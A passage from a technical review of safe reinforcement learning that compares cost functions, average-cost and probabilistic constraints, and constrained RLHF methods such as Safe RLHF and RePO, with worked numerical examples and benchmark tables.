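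A feasibility function estimates whether the agent can still stay safe from a given state if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let h(s) measure danger in state s, with positive values for unsafe states. For the car, h can be its distance past the line, which is negative before the line. In a deterministic environment, the function is

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t)=\max\Big(h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big),$$

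where s′ is the state that follows action a. It records the worst moment of the best possible run. For the first car V is +10, because even full braking leaves it ten metres past the line, and for the second it is −4.

The smallest discounted cost that any policy could achieve would also distinguish the two cars, since it is zero only for the second. But discounting makes a distant accident hard to detect. An unavoidable collision 500 steps away has a discounted cost of 0.007, which can easily be smaller than a critic's errors, whereas V doesn't shrink when the collision is further away.

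The states where V is at or below zero correspond to the final set of the shielding game. Computing V exactly requires a model, as does solving the game. Training can instead estimate V from experience, but the estimate carries no guarantee.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a hand-designed substitute called a safety index. For avoiding collisions it is

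$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest safe distance and ḋ the rate at which the distance changes. The designer chooses σ, n and k, all positive. A car closing in on an obstacle has a negative ḋ, so the index rises with its speed. The constraint requires the index to stay below zero or, if it is already above zero, to fall by at least a set amount at each step.

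For the braking car, suppose d_min is zero, σ is negligible and b is the braking power of 5. With n = ½ and k = 1/√(2b), the index is below zero exactly when the car has room to stop. It is 0.85 for the first car and −0.31 for the second. With n = 1, the index would have to be far more cautious. Under full braking it changes at a rate of v − kb, where v is the speed, so k must be at least 4 to keep the index from rising when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The car would then need a gap of 80 metres, twice its stopping distance.

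Ma and colleagues train one network to predict how each action will change the index and another to set a multiplier for each state. The agent therefore gets a useful signal on every step, even far from any obstacle, and needs no model of its own motion. They report no violations after training converged, both in Safety Gym and in simulated driving with a real vehicle controller. But the theory assumes that some action can satisfy the constraint in every starting state, which is false for the first car. The method also requires measurements of distance and closing speed, and sensible values for its constants depend on how hard the vehicle can brake.

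### Costs from labelled segments

All these costs require somebody to specify in advance what counts as unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), that instead learns the cost from an evaluator's judgements of the agent's behaviour. The evaluator sees a run divided into segments and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The designer supplies the cost limit.

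A marked segment doesn't show which of its steps was unsafe. The natural approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities over the segment. For long segments the product is close to zero, which makes training unstable. For example, if each of 500 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is about 0.007.

RLSF gives every step the label of its whole segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled steps. The best classifier assigns each state-action pair the fraction of its appearances that were in safe segments. If a pair appears 30 times in safe segments and 70 times in unsafe ones, its estimated probability of safety is 0.3. RLSF sets the cost to 1 when this probability is below one half, and to 0 otherwise.

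With enough correctly labelled data, the classifier doesn't miss unsafe states, because they never appear in safe segments. But it can wrongly label harmless states as unsafe if they often appear in the same segments as accidents. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost, but may be more cautious than necessary.

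Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks, using a script in place of a human evaluator. On seven of them, RLSF earned roughly 80 per cent or more of the reward earned by the best run of PPO with a multiplier and access to the true cost. The script gave one label per run on the simpler tasks. On the goal and box-pushing tasks, where contact with small obstacles is brief, it labelled every step, so these tests don't show that the method can work out which step made a run unsafe.

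They also trained Doggo with a cost learned from the Point robot. The learned cost left out readings of the robot's own motion so that it would fit both bodies. On the goal task, Doggo's average cost was 37.3 and its reward was 1.20 with the learned cost, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 with the true cost. Ray and colleagues had conjectured that a cost could carry over between tasks, and this result supports the related claim that it can carry over between robots on the same task.

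RLSF changes who supplies the cost, but the cost is still either 0 or 1. It is useful as a warning mostly because it wrongly marks some harmless states as unsafe, including states that regularly precede accidents.

### TraCeS and labels for whole runs

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, ICML 2026) needs neither the cost function nor the cost limit. An evaluator only judges whether a run has stayed acceptable up to a given point. A run that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable, as with a safety property in the formal sense.

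A recurrent network processes the run step by step and assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.45, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels.

The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so the product of the factors becomes a sum of costs. The three costs are 0, 0.105 and 0.693. The designer chooses what share of runs should be acceptable. The main tests use 90 per cent, which makes the cost limit −log 0.9, also 0.105. PPO with a multiplier can then train on these costs as usual.

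This limit is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose the estimate is 1 for 95 per cent of a policy's runs and 0.01 for the rest. The average estimate is just over 0.95, which meets the 90 per cent target. But the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit, so training would reject the policy.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks. They counted a run as acceptable if it had at most 25 unsafe steps, but did not give TraCeS this rule. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for the eight tasks on which they also tested RLSF, which was given the limit of 25. In the circle tasks the robot has to stay within boundaries, and in the last four it has to stay below a speed limit.

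| Task | PPO with a multiplier, true cost | RLSF | TraCeS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point, circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Point, circle 2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| Car, circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Car, circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
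| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks, while PPO with the true cost exceeded it on five. RLSF often stayed far below the limit, which is consistent with its tendency to overestimate costs. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight shared tasks. It needed fewer labelled runs on every shared task except the two with the Point robot, where it needed more. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS had a lower reward and a higher cost than both other methods. The 90 per cent target refers to the share of acceptable runs, but the tables give average costs instead.

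In these tests, the evaluator labelled each selected run every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in the four tasks with the shortest runs, rather than once per run. TraCeS also began with a network already trained on labelled data. Wrong labels could raise the average cost. With 1,000 labelled runs, Hopper's average cost rose from 18 to 34 when 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and to 49 when 20 per cent were. The average costs for the other three tasks in this test stayed below or only slightly above 25.

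In a small test, one human annotator watched HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs per training run, the TraCeS policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for RLSF.

The learned costs tend to peak around the step that takes the number of unsafe steps past 25. That step breaks the hidden rule, so the peak is in the right place, but the 25 unsafe steps before it were just as unsafe. Whether a step breaks the rule depends on earlier steps, so the policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary of the run so far.

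### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

Sometimes the only record of danger is that a supervisor stopped the run. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., August 2026) uses such records to train a policy from stored runs, without any new driving. Each unsafe run ends at its first unsafe step, which has a cost of 1. Every other step has a cost of 0.

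One approach is to train a network to predict, after each step of a run, whether a supervisor will stop it. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction, starting from 0. Suppose the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the supervisor then stops the run. The first three costs are 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The last is the rise of 0.4 plus a correction of 0.2, which brings the total to 1. If the prediction rises but the run ends without a stop, some costs are negative and the total is 0.

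The signed distance cost that failed in AutoCost also had negative values, and its sum also reduced to a difference between the end and the beginning of the run. But that difference was a change in distance, which has little to do with whether the robot had hit anything. Here the total always equals the original cost of the run, so Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies meet the cost limit and the same policy is best, however poor the predictions are.

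The proof applies to undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 200 counts as 0.13, and moving that cost to step 150 raises its discounted value to 0.22. Redistribution therefore makes a discounted constraint somewhat stricter for accidents with early warning signs. With or without discounting, redistribution gives the cost critic a learning signal at many steps instead of one.

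Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region. For each task, they used 5,000 stored runs from policies trained without regard to safety. An automatic monitor supplied the stop signals. On the highway, for example, it stopped a run when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. They compared the method with training on the raw stop signals, with a classifier of dangerous steps, and with training on reward alone. They tested each chosen policy on 1,000 new runs.

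Redistribution reportedly reduced the rate of violations roughly fivefold. The driving reward was not significantly lower than with reward-only training (p = 0.35), but five training runs per method were too few to detect a moderate loss. The cost critic's estimates also looked more sensible. With raw stop signals, they were near zero even when the car was dangerously close to other cars, while with redistributed costs they rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

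The prediction network learns which situations tend to come before a stop, not which actions cause one. If reckless drivers in the data often use the left lane, being in the left lane could itself acquire a cost. The choice of cost limit also still matters. Under the strictest limit shown for the driving task, the car avoided traffic by leaving the highway.

### Constraints from demonstrations

A person can show the agent good runs instead of labelling bad ones. The learning program looks for situations that the demonstrator avoided even though they would have earned more reward, and infers that they are forbidden. Chirra and colleagues point out that suitable demonstrations are not always available, for instance when the robot's body is very different from a person's. The demonstrator may also have avoided a situation out of habit, or never have encountered it.

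The inferred constraint can be a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. One branch might check whether the front reading is below 0.05, the left reading is below 0.08, and the action is "forward". If the demonstrator never moved forward with such readings, the tree marks the combination as forbidden. A constrained method can use the tree's output as a cost of 0 or 1.

When each question in the tree compares one input with a fixed number, every branch describes a box of intervals. Such a box, paired with a forbidden action, has exactly the form of a safety property. CROP builds its box from the robot's own collisions, but the tree's box comes from a demonstrator's avoidance of collisions.

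### How close a cost comes to a property

Any safety property can be rewritten as a cost that is 1 when the readings lie in the property's box and the policy takes the forbidden action, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of zero, this cost forbids exactly what the property forbids in every state the robot visits. It is still an indicator cost, but it registers a mistake before the collision. Conversely, a threshold turns a graded cost into a region of states to avoid. For example, the evolved cost in AutoCost marks out a band around each hazard.

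However, a cost and the violation value respond to different things when used as training signals. Suppose two robots are five centimetres from a wall and have both just turned away from it. The first robot's policy would turn anywhere in the property's region, while the second's would drive forward in 80 per cent of it. A cost based on position and movement is the same for both. The violation value is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so it detects a fault that the second robot has not yet acted on. It also falls to 0 once the policy obeys the property, whereas a cost for approaching hazards continues to penalise a robot that always turns in time. This may partly explain why distance-based costs reduced reward so much with CPO.

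Costs work better than properties when danger builds up over many steps. CROP takes its box from the state just before the unsafe event. A slow robot that can turn on the spot can usually still avoid the collision from that state, and a property and a short-range distance cost forbid much the same behaviour. One step before crossing the line, the braking car is only about a metre away and still moving at ten metres per second, so a rule against driving on from there would come far too late. A feasibility function signals danger when the car still has 40 metres left, and a redistributed cost can do so too if such speeds usually end in a stop in the stored runs.

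A property is easier to check after training than a learned cost, because a verifier can check the finished network on every input in the property's box. The verifier could in principle also analyse the policy together with a learned cost network, but a proof that the cost stays below 0.3 means little unless somebody knows what a cost of 0.3 corresponds to on the road. A decision-tree constraint avoids this problem because an engineer can read its boxes and pass them to the verifier.

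## Whether a limit on average cost amounts to safety

A more informative cost gives the agent better warning, but the cost limit still applies to an average over runs. Advocates of soft costs and their critics disagree about whether such a limit is a safety requirement. The answer depends on how low the limit is and how training adds up the costs.

### Two policies with the same average

The earlier policy has 100 unsafe events in one run out of 100 and none in the others. A second policy, which has exactly one unsafe event in every run, has the same average of one per run, so both meet a cost limit of 1. But the chance that a run contains any unsafe event is 1 per cent with the first policy and 100 per cent with the second.

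If N is the number of unsafe events in a run, the average is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\Pr(N\ge 1)\times\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge 1].$$

Average cost is the fraction of runs that go wrong multiplied by the average number of unsafe events in those runs. The steady policy has one unsafe event in every run, and the erratic policy has 100 in 1% of its runs, so both have an average cost of 1. The limit applies only to this average, so it does not distinguish between the two policies.

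Which policy is safer depends on the harm. If each contact leaves a scratch that costs the same to repair, the two policies do equal damage and the average measures it correctly. If a single contact could injure someone, the erratic policy is much safer. But if the robot can withstand ten contacts but not a hundred, the steady policy is safer.

### Seven constraints and how they are related

Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraints in their survey. Four limit an average or a probability over runs: the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, the expected cost at each step, or the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The other three must hold with probability one, or "almost surely". One caps the total cost of every run, and two cap the cost of every step, with a cap that is either fixed or changes over time.

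The choice of constraint can reverse the ranking of the two policies:

| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An average of at most one event per run | meets it | meets it |
| At most a 5% chance of any event | breaks it | meets it |
| At most one event in every run | meets it | breaks it |
| No event in any run | breaks it | breaks it |

About half of the algorithms in the survey's overview limit the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues expect almost-sure constraints to give more safety and less reward.

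They also show which constraints can replace others. A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is a limit on expected total cost, where each visit costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A cap on the total cost of every run is equivalent to a changing cap on each step, which is the total cap minus the cost already incurred. If the total cap is 3 and a run has incurred a cost of 2 so far, the next step may cost at most 1. Because costs are never negative, a run stays within the total cap exactly when every step stays within its own cap.

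Wachi and colleagues use the same argument to turn a limit on expected total cost into limits on the expected cost of each step. This is less useful, because the step limits depend on the policy. Suppose the limit is an average of one unsafe step per two-step run. A policy that is always unsafe at just the first step meets this limit, and so does one that is always unsafe at just the second. Fixed step limits that allow both policies also allow a policy that is unsafe at both steps, which exceeds the original limit. With a cap on every run, the agent can calculate its remaining allowance from the run so far. It can't do this with a limit on the average, which also depends on other runs.

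A limit on average cost is unsuitable for some tasks. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Mars rovers, where a single violation could be catastrophic. They require the cost of every step to stay under that step's cap, even during training. However, the agent may have no permitted action left, as when the cap is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5.

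The MASE algorithm estimates each action's cost with a margin of error and allows only actions whose highest plausible cost is under the cap. If no action qualifies, it stops the run, returns the agent to the start and penalises the action that led to that state. MASE had no violations in grid-world and Safety Gym tests, even during training. But it assumes that an emergency stop works from any state, which is false for a car travelling too fast to brake in time.

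### When a low average is enough

A limit on the average can also limit the chance of an accident. Give each run a score of 1 if it contains any unsafe event and 0 if it does not. The score is never larger than N, so its average, which is the probability of any unsafe event, is never larger than the average of N:

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, limiting the average cost per run to 0.05 keeps the chance of any unsafe step in a run at or below 5 per cent. A limit of 25, which Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym, shows only that this probability is at most 25, which is true of every probability. A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps in runs of 1,000 steps might have 25 in every run, or 1,000 in 2.5 per cent of runs and none in the others. The chance that a run includes an unsafe step can therefore be anything from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

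Even this high limit restricts the worst runs somewhat. At most a quarter of runs can contain 100 or more unsafe steps, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 25.

A low limit can be much stricter than the designer intended if unsafe steps come in clusters. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to cross a forbidden zone, and each step there has a cost of 1. With a limit of 0.05 on the average cost per run, it may cross the zone in only 0.25 per cent of runs. If the designer would have accepted 5 per cent, the robot gives up reward to be safer than the designer required.

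### Accidents late in a run

The inequality applies to an undiscounted count. With a discount factor of 0.99, an event at step 300 counts as only 0.049. A robot that collides once in every run, always at step 300, therefore meets a limit of 0.05 on the discounted count, even though its chance of a collision is 100 per cent.

Discounting makes more sense if the run might end at any moment. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, the probability that the robot is still running after t steps is 0.99^t, which is the same as the discount. The discounted total is then the expected number of unsafe events before the run ends, which happens after about 100 steps on average. That is a reasonable measure for a robot whose owner may switch it off at any time, but not for one that always runs for 500 steps.

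### A cost designed to limit the chance of an accident

Defenders of average costs can build the inequality into the cost itself. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid robot and a drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted the probability that a run contains any unsafe step to be at most δ. In a run of T + 1 steps, numbered 0 to T, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the cost limit is 0.

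The term −δ/(T + 1) appears at every step, so over a run it adds up to −δ. The total cost is therefore N − δ. If its average is at most 0, then

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\le\mathbb{E}[N]\le\delta.$$

This is the same as an indicator cost with a limit of δ. With δ at 0.1, a run with one unsafe step has a total cost of 0.9 and a safe run has a total cost of −0.1, so nine safe runs offset one unsafe step. Mestres and colleagues credit the undiscounted result to a 2023 paper by Paternain and others. They also considered a signal that depends only on whether the whole run stayed safe, which would have constrained the probability directly. Learning tended to stall with it, possibly because the signal was too sparse.

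However, they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and the guarantee then weakens to

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\le\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The bound is too loose to rule anything out for either the humanoid or the drone. An episode for the humanoid lasts ten seconds, or 500 steps, so κ is about 30, and with δ at 0.1 the bound is 3. The drone makes 1,000 decisions in ten seconds, which raises κ to about 2,300, and with δ at 0.05 the bound is about 115.

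A better proof would not solve the problem. Over the humanoid's 500 steps, the discounted credits add up to about 0.020, while a single unsafe step at step 400, eight seconds after the start, has a discounted cost of 0.018. A humanoid that broke its safety rule once at that point in every run would therefore still meet the limit. Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the guarantee but makes the humanoid's allowance 30 times smaller.

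This problem is probably smaller in the training program than the formula suggests. The program collects segments of 24 or 32 steps from all stages of an episode and discounts each cost only relative to earlier steps in the same segment, so an unsafe step in the eighth second should count about as much as one in the first. The proof does not cover this shortcut, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also break other assumptions of the proof, including the required number of runs per update.

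The method has no multiplier. It checks the policy update that PPO proposes against estimates of the constraint and of how the update would change it. If the update fails, the method substitutes the closest update that passes.

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl with a separate policy for each task. It had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the floor while squatting, and keep its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. In simulation, the new method learned both movements within these limits, unlike plain PPO. On squatting, it was safer than PPO with a multiplier at a similar reward, and it beat CPO on both safety and reward. A well-chosen fixed penalty worked about as well, but the right penalty size varied greatly between tasks and was not known in advance.

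The drone had to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The new method kept the rate of constraint violations low throughout training and earned a task reward comparable to that of PPO, which violated the constraint more often. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These flights show that the policy can work on hardware, but measuring a failure rate of 5 per cent would take many repeated flights.

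### Keeping track of the remaining allowance

Even a strict limit on the chance of an accident applies to the average over runs, not to each starting position. A policy could meet the limit by being safe from most starting positions, yet crash every time from a few others.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a simulated double pendulum that the agent had to balance. The pendulum moved deterministically, but its starting position varied. CPO and TRPO with a multiplier met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In a few runs they behaved much like unconstrained TRPO.

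Sauté RL requires every run to stay within the limit. It adds one number to the state, the remaining allowance z, which starts at the cost limit d and falls as costs occur:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 in their experiments, so z is what remains of the limit. The agent receives its normal reward unless z is negative, in which case it receives a large fixed penalty at each step instead. With an infinite penalty, a policy can have a finite expected return only if it stays within the limit with probability one.

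The policy can now respond to how much of its allowance it has already used. A robot might cut through a forbidden zone with 20 unsafe steps left but go around it with only one left. Under an ordinary cost limit, the policy makes the same choice in both cases if the sensor readings are the same. When Sootla and colleagues removed the allowance from the state but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious and left much of its allowance unused.

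They trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, all three algorithms they adapted stayed within the allowance in every run, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some. This does not quite establish safety with probability one, since 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

In Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the allowance even with Sauté RL, while CPO and TRPO with a multiplier exceeded it regularly. Most Sauté RL runs earned as much reward as TRPO with a multiplier, but a few very cautious ones lowered the average. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but penalties of 10,000 or more produced new violations, probably for numerical reasons.

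An allowance can also change after training. Policies trained with random allowances between 5 and 100 met allowances of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with an allowance of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, and the robot must still detect unsafe events during operation. Its constraint is also only as strict as the allowance. With an allowance of 25, a robot can collide 25 times in every run and still satisfy the constraint with probability one.

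### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

The inequality between the average cost and the chance of an accident requires costs that are never negative. Mestres and colleagues give a credit for safe steps, but the inequality still holds because the total credit is the same in every run. In language models, a safe answer can have a large negative cost, so the inequality may not hold.

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked answers separately on helpfulness and harm, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety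 labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. A multiplier balances reward against cost, as it does for robots.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the requirement they wanted, a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a rule on all possible answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for the many later methods that also limit the average.

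Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds and added adversarial prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. In a comparison of training methods, none of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did.

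Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of a limit on average cost "safety compensation". Suppose a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, although one of its answers is harmful. If all its answers had one of these two costs, up to two thirds of them could be harmful and the model would still meet the limit.

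Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. This average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so a limit of zero restores the requirement Dai and colleagues started from. During training, safe answers affect the model only through their helpfulness, while for unsafe answers RePO also subtracts a weighted cost. The weight can never fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

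They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to different sets of prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
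| Llama 3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama, Safe RLHF met the average limit by a wide margin, but 23 per cent of the answers were unsafe. RePO also scored higher on helpfulness for both models. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training on the average constraint did not make it safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

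The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of limiting each answer. RePO also reached a lower average cost, and Safe RLHF might have produced fewer unsafe answers with a stricter limit, which its formula allows. The averages are close for Alpaca, but there Peng and colleagues used a model released by the Safe RLHF team instead of training their own. The same cost model guided training and judged the answers. GPT-4 rated many more answers unsafe, though it also rated RePO well ahead.

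### Limits on individual answers

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the original Safe RLHF method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even its limit on average cost. The paper's method adds a high-confidence guarantee, but only for expected cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian guarantee covers only an average over training, as in the two-room problem, and that averaging a large language model's parameters does not produce one good policy. It instead proposes a fixed penalty on max(E[C], 0), which applies only when the average cost is above zero. With answers costing −10 and 5, this penalty is zero, whereas RePO would penalise the harmful second answer. The paper argues that limiting the cost of every answer would be brittle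 because training would focus on the worst violation.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model should be no more costly at any quantile, so that its worst 1 per cent of answers, for example, are no worse than the reference model's worst 1 per cent. Their training constraint is weaker. It adds up the improvements across quantiles,

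$$\int_0^1\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and κ is here the required improvement. Any quantile that gets worse counts as zero. Suppose half of the reference model's answers cost −2 and half cost 5, while the new model's cost −10 and 6. The safe half improves by 8, so the integral is 4, even though the harmful half has become worse. Safe answers can therefore still compensate for harmful ones. Giving more weight to the highest costs, as Chittepu and colleagues also propose, reduces this problem. They report more harmless answers than with Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, and competitive helpfulness.

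The most direct alternative gives each training example its own multiplier. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers instead of from rewards. It requires the probability of refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every harmless prompt. A model therefore cannot make up for answering one dangerous request by being more likely to refuse another, or by refusing harmless requests.

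Some examples may have constraints that the model cannot satisfy without harming its other abilities. The method therefore learns how far to relax each constraint and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the relaxation, so one large relaxation is penalised more than several small ones with the same total. This answers part of the objection about brittleness, but it makes the constraints soft again. In tests on small language models, Hounie and colleagues found fewer large violations and largely unchanged performance. However, the multipliers are tied to the training prompts, so protection on a new prompt depends on how well the model generalises.

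Limits on average cost are still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same limit on expected cost as Safe RLHF, but balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

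## Whether learned properties do better in tests

A policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still have accidents, but this doesn't show that training on safety properties would lead to fewer. The main experiments compare policies trained on properties with policies trained on indicator costs. The two central studies date from 2023. Marzari's thesis adds more baselines, and a related method uses the regions around past failures differently.

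### Hand-written rules in an unfamiliar arena

Marchesini and colleagues trained their robot among either fixed obstacles or moving cylinders. In the main experiments, the robot's laser could detect the obstacles, but the robot could drive through them. This gave it an incentive to drive unsafely, because cutting through an obstacle got it to the goal sooner.

They trained four versions of PPO ten times each: one with no safety signal, one with a fixed penalty for each collision, one with a penalty equal to the violation value, and one with a Lagrange multiplier. The violation value came from hand-written properties plus the one generated after each unsafe event. They then tested the best policy from each run in a larger arena not used in training, with fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes. The ranges are standard deviations.

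| Training signal | Goals reached | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety signal | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 |
| Fixed penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 |
| Violation value | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 |

The violation value gave about 2.3 unsafe steps per goal, compared with 4.0 for the fixed penalty and 7.3 for the multiplier. Its cost was 7.6 lower than with the fixed penalty, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference is probably real. The comparison with the fixed penalty is the best controlled of the three, because both methods subtract a number from the reward and otherwise train in the same way. However, part of the advantage may come from the earlier warning that hand-written properties can give, and a distance-based cost could also provide that warning.

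The multiplier's cost was almost the same as the violation value's. Marchesini and colleagues had set its cost limit to the average cost of the fixed-penalty method, so training didn't require it to be any safer than that. At that level of safety, the robot did far worse with the multiplier, reaching a third as many goals. With moving obstacles, it didn't learn to navigate effectively even in training. But the comparison used a single limit for each arena, and Stooke and colleagues had shown that Lagrangian training is sensitive to its step size and to the scale of the reward. The poor results could therefore come from a weakness of the method or from a poor choice of settings.

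### Region size and a drone

Marchesini and colleagues compared properties whose intervals all had the same fixed size with properties that allowed any goal position. The properties that allowed any goal position covered wider regions and worked better. This makes sense because driving into a nearby obstacle is dangerous wherever the goal is, and a region tied to one goal position covers only a small share of the dangerous situations. Even the fixed-size regions did better than the fixed penalty, which matters for tasks where nobody knows how wide to make each interval.

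They also tried the method on a simulated drone from a standard set of safety tasks. Rules for a drone are hard to write by hand, so they used only generated properties, with regions of size 0.05 around each unsafe state. This tests learned properties more directly than the navigation experiment did. With the multiplier, the cost was hard to keep below its limit of 20, and the reward was lower than with the penalty methods. The violation value gave the best balance of reward and cost. However, all the methods used settings from the navigation experiment, and a multiplier tuned for the drone might have done better.

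In arenas where a collision ended the run, methods that used the violation value again reached as many goals as the methods without it, or more. Marchesini and colleagues found that the advantage was clearer when runs continued after a collision, because the robot then met more unsafe situations in each run.

### CROP against hand-written rules

The CROP experiments of Marzari and colleagues used similar arenas, but the robot had 21 laser readings covering all directions instead of 11. They needed the wider view because a moving obstacle can approach from behind. They again trained each method ten times and tested the policies in an unfamiliar arena:

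| Training signal | Goals reached | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

CROP had the best average on both measures, but its lead was small over the fixed penalty, which is a plain deduction for each collision and uses no regions or sampling. The difference was 0.6 in cost (standard error about 0.3) and 0.4 in goals (standard error about 0.5), and either could be due to chance.

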